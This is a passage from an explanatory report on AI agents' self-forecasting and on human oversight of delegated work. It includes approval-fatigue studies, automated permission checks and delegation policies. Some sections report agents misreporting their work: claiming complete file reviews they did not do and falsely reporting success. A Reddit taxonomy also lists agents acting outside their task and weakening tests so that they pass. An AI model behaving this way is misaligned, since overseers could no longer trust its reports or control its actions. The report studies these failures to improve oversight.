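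Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to rank tasks barely improved. They could already identify some bad contracts at the start, but their estimates of success were too high for them to turn those contracts down. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at about the same rate and earned almost nothing. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after repeated feedback that it had failed. Lower confidence can therefore improve an agent's decisions, but only if the agent can already distinguish, to some extent, tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail.

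In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software tasks and forecast their chance of success after every action. Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. At first they got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete. Their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and they ended up worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most OpenAI models improved slightly. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at this at the end than at the first step, and models that reason at length before acting had no advantage.

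Confidence rose during the work in this experiment and fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The models and prompts differed, and Kaddour and colleagues instructed the model to look for signs of confusion. A supervisor shouldn't infer much from either trend without knowing the usual pattern of that agent's forecasts.

### Signals that come late

Agents that search for information seem to judge their finished work better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Kimi K2.6, on hard research questions that took up to 80 searches and page visits. The models stated their confidence as a figure at every step. The last figure had an average AUROC of 0.85, far above anything in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Halfway through, stated confidence and all measures based on word probabilities had AUROCs of 0.60 or lower, and at 90% of the way all were still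 below 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included such a switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence in a line of search does little to predict whether the final answer will be wrong if the agent is about to drop that line. Before the last switch, confidence was nearly unrelated to the outcome, and it became more informative over the next five steps. Those steps are also closer to the end of the task, so some of this improvement would have happened anyway.

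Results on coding tasks support their explanation better. An agent that types commands into a computer changes files as it goes, so early mistakes tend to last, and it changes direction less often. On 89 such tasks, three of the models had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

These scores also show that coding itself didn't cause the poor forecasts of finished patches. A likelier reason is that Kaddour's reviewers saw only a patch and could not run it, while Li's agents had seen the results of their own commands. But Li's agents were still badly overconfident. On the research questions, their final confidence averaged 65%, more than twice their success rate.

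Users of ordinary agents see a final message instead of a confidence figure, and that message can be misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files. The agents did not read all the files in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

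In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents wrongly reported success in 44% to 52% of their failures on customer-service tasks where only the agent could act on the system. When a simulated customer could also check the result, agents wrongly reported success in 3% of their failures.

### Using the whole run

Developers have tried three main ways to get a better forecast. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, from Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leaves the agent as it is and looks for warning signs in the record of its work:

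1. Run the agent on tasks with known answers, and save the probability the model gave to each word it wrote.
2. Reduce each run to 48 numbers. Some describe the first and last steps, while others describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step and how long the run was.
3. Fit a weighted sum of these numbers to the known successes and failures (a logistic regression).
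4. Apply the same weights to new runs.

The table compares a version that keeps only the most useful numbers with the agent's own stated confidence.

| Questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
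| Expert exam questions (HLE) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

On the exam questions, the method removed almost all of the calibration error but hardly improved discrimination.

How well the fitted weights transfer to new tasks depends on how similar those tasks are to the ones used for fitting. Weights fitted on SimpleQA worked as well on another set of factual questions as weights fitted on that set. On the science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.63 and the calibration error tripled. Weights from a multiple-choice test ranked runs on the expert exam just as well as weights fitted on the exam itself, but the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.50. A supervisor could still have used those scores to decide which runs to check first, but not as probabilities.

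Zhang and colleagues also fitted one set of weights to seven kinds of question and applied it to GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. These weights were better calibrated than weights fitted on GAIA, but worse at ranking (0.65 compared with 0.69). The method helped with all six models they tried, but that doesn't show that weights fitted to one model would work for another. The method also needs word probabilities, which many companies don't release for their best models.

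### Training on the outcome

Instead of analysing the agent from outside, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained it to give better forecasts. The agent attempts each task six times and gives a confidence figure c, from 0 to 1, with every action. When an attempt ends, its outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) becomes the label for every step in it. Each step then earns a reward of

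1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is highest on average when the agent reports its chance of success honestly. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, reporting 20% earns an average of 0.84, while reporting 80% earns 0.48. Ordinary training on whether each step is correct does not work well because many different actions can lead to success.

Hathidara tested a small model (7 billion parameters) in text games and a simulated web shop. Training on recorded runs raised the AUROC for predicting failure from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. Long runs usually fail, so any signal that falls over time appears to predict failure. Some of the improvement remained after he removed this effect.

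After the agent trained by playing ALFWorld, one of the games, the AUROC for its first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward version. This is better evidence that the agent can tell when it will fail, because step number predicts almost nothing about success that early. Of the most confident 10% of early steps, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training and 20% overall. The calibration error fell much more, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but largely because the agent had learned that it usually fails.

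The agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This could help someone decide which tasks to delegate, but not which of three attempts to keep. In a second game, the agent learned to tell good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. But Hathidara trained it separately for that game, so the result shows that the method can work in another game without showing that a trained agent can forecast its success on unfamiliar tasks.

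### Reading internal states

A model may also hold information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in what it writes. As it writes, it passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to estimate an agent's chances from these numbers. One of their methods takes the final list at the end of each action, averages these lists over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to known outcomes. The other measures how much the numbers change between steps.

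They compared both methods with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, using three small models on three kinds of coding task. The better of the two had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task, between 0.70 and 0.84. This comparison favors the two methods because the better one was picked after the results were known. The first method alone still beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of the nine combinations, while the second did so in only five.

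Of the three repairs, this one best separates failing runs from successful ones on coding tasks, but its evidence is the narrowest. The tasks took at most ten turns. The first method averages over the entire run, so its results don't show how early it could warn of failure. Mammen and colleagues fitted it separately for each model and each kind of task. The numbers inside one model have no fixed relation to those inside another, so a new model would need its own fit. Only someone with access to the model's internals could make one.

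Comparing repeated runs of the same task requires no training or access to the model's internals. If an agent does a task four times and the runs disagree, the result is doubtful. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the best measure of agreement between runs had an average AUROC of 0.71. Asking the model to judge its own record takes much less computation and had an average of 0.69. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they picked the best version for each model and task set afterwards. Agreement is an unreliable signal when an agent usually fails. One agent completed only 11% of telecom tasks, and the AUROC of one agreement measure fell to 0.34 because the runs mostly agreed on failures. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore advise testing any signal on the model and tasks where it will be used.

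### What a supervisor can do with a weak signal

A signal too weak to justify trusting a result can still help a supervisor decide what to review first. For Li and colleagues' research agents, confidence was more useful for this at the end of a run than halfway through. If a supervisor had flagged every run with less than 90% confidence at the halfway point, 64% of the flagged runs would have been failures, hardly more than the 62% among all runs. At the end, the same threshold would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would have been failures. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave more right answers than making the agent pause and reconsider partway through, for a similar number of steps.

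Suppose an agent returns 100 results, of which 20 are wrong, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66:

| Agent's confidence | Results | Wrong | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 95% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 99% | 50 | 6 | 12% |

A review takes half an hour and catches three quarters of the errors, and an error that gets through wastes four hours. By the rule for when to check, a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.5/(0.75 × 4), or about 17%. A supervisor who believed the agent's figures would expect error rates of 10%, 5% and 1% and review nothing, but one who had recorded the actual error rates would review the first two groups.

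| Policy | Errors that get through | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 20 | 80 |
| Review everything | 5 | 70 |
| Review 50 at random | 12.5 | 75 |
| Review the 20 least confident | 14 | 66 |
| Review the 50 least confident | 9.5 | 63 |

Ranking saves 12 hours compared with reviewing the same number of results at random, and 7 hours compared with reviewing everything. But the supervisor needs good records to set the threshold. Six errors in 50 results are compatible with a true error rate from about 6% to 24%, so the most confident group might also need reviewing.

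The stakes also limit how much a weak signal can help. If an uncaught error wastes less than about 1.7 hours, no group is worth reviewing. If it wastes more than about 5.6 hours, every group is worth reviewing, and the supervisor can use the agent's confidence only to decide where to start.

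## How well do people supervise agents over long tasks?

An agent's confidence poorly predicts whether it will succeed, so a lot depends on how well people supervise it. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The user writes a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed a permission prompt before acting, and the user approved or rejected each action. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent act without these prompts.

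### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

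The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. People also tended to be less involved in harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic's explanation is that people learn to monitor. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that experienced users have stopped monitoring and interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that they may bring harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people turning off default approval prompts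 they never liked.

Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

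The switch to auto-approval could raise the interruption rate by itself, since people who are asked to approve each action can reject it instead of interrupting. But it probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If the interruption rate in each mode had stayed constant while the share of auto-approved sessions grew from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others. A gap that large seems unlikely, so the tasks or people's habits must have changed as well.

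### Monitoring or not looking?

Interruption rates alone can't show how well people supervise agents because they leave out the mistakes that nobody interrupted. Suppose an agent goes wrong in ten turns out of 100, and two users each interrupt nine turns, a rate of 9%. One stops eight of the bad turns, while the other interrupts at random and stops about one.

Better evidence would come from tracking the share of an agent's mistakes that the same people catch as they gain experience, on tasks of similar difficulty. Comparing new users with experienced ones is not enough, because people who had bad experiences may have quit long before their 750th session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches. They would also track whether people take longer to review complicated actions and ask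 for more information when the stakes rise. If people have stopped looking, their review times should shrink while their approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that supervisors may learn to score well on these measures without supervising well.

Surveys give a partial answer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

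Developers paid less attention to individual actions. Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one kind of action, such as going online or changing production settings, without looking closely. Those who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% compared with 67%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, but they suggest that both explanations are partly right, since people watch where the work is going but neglect the individual steps.

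Even experts may rarely watch an agent as it works. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them with long programming experience, in the summer of 2025. The developers seldom followed an agent in real time. They agreed on a plan beforehand, and afterwards they often treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also gave agents small tasks, so skipping the monitoring carried fairly little risk. The same habits are riskier with an agent that works for hours.

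### Approving without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. To explain the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

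Anthropic sees the 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many similar requests start approving them without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, since a careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The difference in approval rates between prompts and plans also hints at fatigue, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

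Reading an approval prompt may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on users' files. Auto-approval was a factor in 80, and uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. For example, a prompt may show a command to run a setup script without showing what the script will do.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a practice environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

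| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only what the automated check let through, they would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

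The testers also had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and a deleted file would not have affected them. People protecting their own work would probably do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59%.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Its staff had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. They may have preferred to approve each action themselves when working on important systems, where mistakes do more damage however careful the review.

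Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product and chose the comparison itself. The earlier, more cautious post reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and that the check should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. The experiment compares the check with people clicking through prompts, a much lower standard than careful review.

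### Checking the finished work

People can also review an agent's work after it finishes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an independent laboratory study, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though they knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

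In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the supplied tests, but these extra checks often didn't expose the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

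In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the results of their first three tasks did not make their confidence a better guide to whether the program met the requirements in the next three.

Reviewing a record of an agent's actions has similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to an order, although the basket contained only two. The researchers then tested a clearer display on another 12 people, who found errors faster but were not noticeably more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who had used the old display. People who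 accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

### What a weak check is worth

These detection rates change when checking pays. For the clerk, with 5-minute checks and 100-minute errors, a perfect check paid whenever the chance of success was below 95%. If the check caught only 13.6% of errors, like the testers, the threshold would be

1 − 5/(0.136 × 100) ≈ 63%

| Errors caught, as in | Detection rate | Checking pays when the chance of success is below |
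|---|---|---|
| A perfect check | 100% | 95% |
| Hidden defects in short programs | 39% | 87% |
| Dangerous command, early in a session | 17% | 71% |
| Dangerous command, all testers | 13.6% | 63% |
| Dangerous command, after 50 prompts | 5% | Never |

With a 5% detection rate, a check would break even only if the agent were certain to fail. A clerk who caught so few failures would do better to accept everything or find a better way to check.

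A glance at a permission prompt takes only seconds, so it can be worthwhile even if it catches little. But dangerous commands are much rarer than wrong invoices. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read. Reading them all takes 83 minutes and gives a 13.6% chance of stopping the dangerous one. This is worthwhile only if the command would do more than about 10 hours of damage, or 28 hours at the lower detection rate after 50 prompts. Deleting a company's live database could easily do that much, but overwriting a scratch file would not.

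### The irony of automation

Psychologists knew about these problems long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was written when industrial plants were replacing manual control with computers and keeping human operators to watch for faults. It argued that automation makes the operators' remaining job harder. Companies install the automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

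Supervision is difficult partly because failures are rare. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, and it is even easier to click "approve" without noticing what is being approved.

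Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of the same effect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who returns to an agent after three hours similarly has to work out which files it changed and why before they can judge whether its next step makes sense. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track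 changes across files, sessions or agents.

Operators who only monitor a system also gradually lose the skill to take over, because they don't practice it. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields about three decades later and found that the ironies remained, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

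A supervisor can usually pause a coding agent for an hour without harm, unlike an industrial plant or an aircraft in flight. Software developers can also undo many changes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. Poor situation awareness will therefore often waste time rather than cause a disaster, if someone notices the problem before it spreads.

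### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and people maintain these by using them. The more an agent does, the fewer chances its supervisor has to look for evidence or solve a problem alone.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human approval, so if tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve and harder to check. The loop is a prediction, and they offer no measurements of it in a real system.

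Their evidence that people lose skills comes from several fields. They cite studies linking heavy use of automation or AI to weaker critical thinking and poorer detection of abnormalities, and an experiment that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers' complaints that watching agents is stultifying, and the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed.

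Much of this research studied people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised an agent for months. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so it might disappear after a night's sleep and isn't evidence of a lasting loss of ability. The only test of lasting loss is a small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, which found no link between people's experience with agents and how well they fixed hidden defects. With 36 participants, it could easily have missed a modest decline.

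The same study suggests that people can improve. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks, and one participant had begun to suspect a trap. Supervisors in ordinary work seldom learn about the errors they missed, so they rarely can improve this way.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Perhaps a stronger reply is that people lack feedback, and they can't adapt to errors they never discover.

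Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that supervision wears down, and that no display can fix an exhausting shift. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support them, since the improved display saved time without making people more accurate.

The most radical objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to align models with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on human preferences repeats the mistakes of inattentive raters. Their answer is good against the claim that people can stop supervising altogether, but weaker against the narrower claim that software should take over the checks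 people do worst. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some automated checks themselves.

### The failures users notice

What a supervisor looks for depends partly on what they think agents get wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to find posts describing delegation failures, in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user had not expected or wanted. They found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

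| Group | Typical complaint about the agent | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from the plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Works outside the task or acts without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounds too sure or gives in too easily | 6.8% |
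| Exposure of information | Shares private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | Passes the test but misses the point | 1.9% |

The table shows shares of complaints, and people complain only about what they notice. They easily notice an agent stuck in a loop but may not notice one that quietly weakens a test, so failures of the second kind may be missing from the table. The posts also came mostly from people who use agents for coding.

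Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to judge five categories each, using short scenarios. Users expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, and 5 of the 17 people who judged it had experienced it, while 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to a user despite contrary evidence. People may have rated some failures as serious partly because they are hidden. But if the pattern is real, the interruptions in Anthropic's data could mostly be responses to less serious problems.

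People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, and they were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned how to deal with it. But they could only report the instances they had noticed, so their experience would make any failure seem easier to notice than it is. Users who had suffered a severely damaging failure may also have given up on agents before the study began.

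Supervisors who rely on memory to decide what to check will also overlook kinds of failure they have already experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants for an example without showing them any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Of the 16 people who later judged excessive flattery, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

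### Does knowing the work protect people?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. The model also judged whether the session succeeded, and Anthropic called a success verified if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation.

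Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Training as a programmer mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

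This shows that knowledgeable people get more from an agent, but not that they catch its mistakes. A program that ignored refunds but passed its tests could count as a verified success. The ratings of expertise may also be partly circular. The model based them in part on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

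Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is much smaller but tests error-catching better. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so expertise in the task seems to protect people more than familiarity with the tool.

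That protection doesn't reliably stop experts from adopting an agent's preference when several options are defensible, as the farming trial showed. It also doesn't extend beyond their area of expertise. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit".

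Experts also have more to check. In Anthropic's data, an expert's request typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Even if experts caught errors at more than three times the rate of novices, as they did in the laboratory, they would still miss more errors per request if each request produced five times as much output and errors were equally common in it.

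Today's experts mostly learned their work by doing it without agents. Bainbridge described a similar situation in 1983, when former manual operators supervised new automatic plants with skills that later generations could not be expected to have. A trainee clerk who has only approved an assistant's invoices may never learn the tax rules well enough to spot a wrong one.

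## How can delegation be arranged so that it stays matched to reliability?

People catch few of an agent's errors when they approve its actions one by one. They can instead decide in advance which kinds of task need their attention, using a delegation policy that specifies, for each kind, whether the agent may act freely, must report afterwards, must ask first or should not do the task at all. The choice depends on how often the agent fails at the task, how much harm an error would do, whether people can undo it and how easily they can check the result.

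### Sorting tasks into four groups

Suppose the accounts clerk now has an agent that can edit files and send email, and the clerk is considering giving it four kinds of work. The figures are invented, and all time spent or lost is in minutes.

| Task | Chance of an error | Cost if nobody finds it | Cost if found afterwards | Time to check | Time to do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing incoming email | 2% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
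| Entering invoices in the ledger | 10% | 100 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Emailing payment reminders | 5% | 300 | 300 | 2 | 12 |
| Settling disputed invoices | 40% | 500 | 60 | 25 | 40 |

A check catches 80% of errors. Asking first adds two minutes to each check, because it interrupts the clerk. The average cost per task is then:

| Task | Act freely | Report afterwards | Ask first | Do not delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
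| Filing incoming email | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Entering invoices in the ledger | 10 | 4.4 | 6 | 15 |
| Emailing payment reminders | 15 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Settling disputed invoices | 200 | 84 | 67 | 40 |

Each task has a different best policy. The choice between reporting and asking depends on how hard an error is to undo. Asking first saves an average of 0.4 minutes of repairs on a ledger entry, which doesn't justify a two-minute interruption. On a payment reminder it saves 12 minutes, because nobody can unsend an email. The clerk should keep the disputed invoices, since the agent often gets them wrong and checking its work takes more than half as long as doing it. (The figures leave out the clerk's own mistakes and the time it takes to redo rejected work.)

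Changing how the agent works can move a task into a group that takes less time to oversee. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing drafts, doing dry runs and moving files to a recycle bin. If the agent held every reminder in an outbox for a day, cancelling a bad one might take one minute instead of 300. Reporting afterwards would then take 5 minutes per reminder, less than asking first. The paper also recommends explicitly assigning a form of oversight to each kind of sensitive action, including payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

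*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a much broader framework. It lists 11 characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, including subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference) and contextuality (how much background the agent needs, some of it sensitive). A proof that software can check requires little trust in whoever wrote it, while open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive supervision.

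Tomašev and colleagues also borrow ideas from research on human organizations. One is span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise well. If each agent returns a result every 30 minutes and each result takes six minutes to review, five agents fill a supervisor's day. Another is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions a worker carries out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that when agents delegate to other agents, a wide zone of indifference lets a misunderstanding pass from one agent to the next. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person.

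This part of the proposal depends on agents asking when they should, and their poor forecasts of their own success suggest that they often won't. Always requiring approval for payments avoids this problem but interrupts people even when a payment is obviously fine.

### How a track record supports more autonomy

The chance of an error is the figure in the clerk's table that changes most as models improve, and a track record is a good way to estimate it. If an agent fails at a share p of tasks, and the failures are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

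(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 60 independent checks without a failure, the clerk can rule out failure rates above about 5%.

The clerk can use this bound to decide when to stop checking ledger entries. With the figures above, checking an entry afterwards is worthwhile as long as the agent gets more than about 2.6% of entries wrong, so the clerk would need about 114 clean checks before stopping. But the clerk's checks miss a fifth of errors, so a clean check is weaker evidence than an entry known to be correct. The bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and the number of checks needed rises to about 143. If a check caught only 39% of errors, as happened with the hidden defects in short programs, 60 clean checks would only rule out error rates above about 13%.

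The earlier checks still count after a single failure. One failure in 60 checks gives an upper bound of just under 8% on the failure rate, and another 33 clean checks bring it down to 5%. But the clerk has to count the failure too, because someone who starts again from zero after each failure will eventually get 60 clean checks in a row from almost any agent.

The count should restart for a new kind of task, because success at one kind is weak evidence about another. Sixty correct domestic invoices would not have revealed the assistant's trouble with foreign ones. It should also restart for a new model version, which may be better on average but still fail at something the old one did well.

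Restarting the checks for each new version takes a lot of work when developers release one every few months. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead starts from an estimate based on benchmark results and adjusts it after every success or failure. The clerk could likewise use the old version's record as a starting point. If 60 clean checks of the old version counted as six of the new one, the clerk would need 54 more to reach 60. Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight the earlier evidence should get.

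A clean record is weak evidence against rare, severe failures. An agent that deletes the customer database once in 2,000 tasks has a 97% chance of passing 60 checks, and ruling out that failure rate would take about 6,000 checks without a failure. Anyone delegating to the agent needs safeguards that work even if it fails, such as backups, spending limits and an account without permission to delete the database.

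### Where a person can step in

Limits of this kind take effect before the work begins and require no attention afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* calls them "a priori control" and distinguishes them from oversight through planning with the agent, monitoring it and reviewing its work. A person who wants to judge the work itself can intervene at five points.

| Point | What it is good for | Main weakness |
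|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the plan | Correcting misunderstandings before work starts | Misses errors in carrying out the plan |
| Approving each step | Stopping a single harmful action | Interrupts constantly and leads to approval fatigue |
| Checking at milestones | Finding errors before later work builds on them | Someone has to be available during the task |
| Auditing a sample | Noticing that reliability has changed | Lets most individual errors through |
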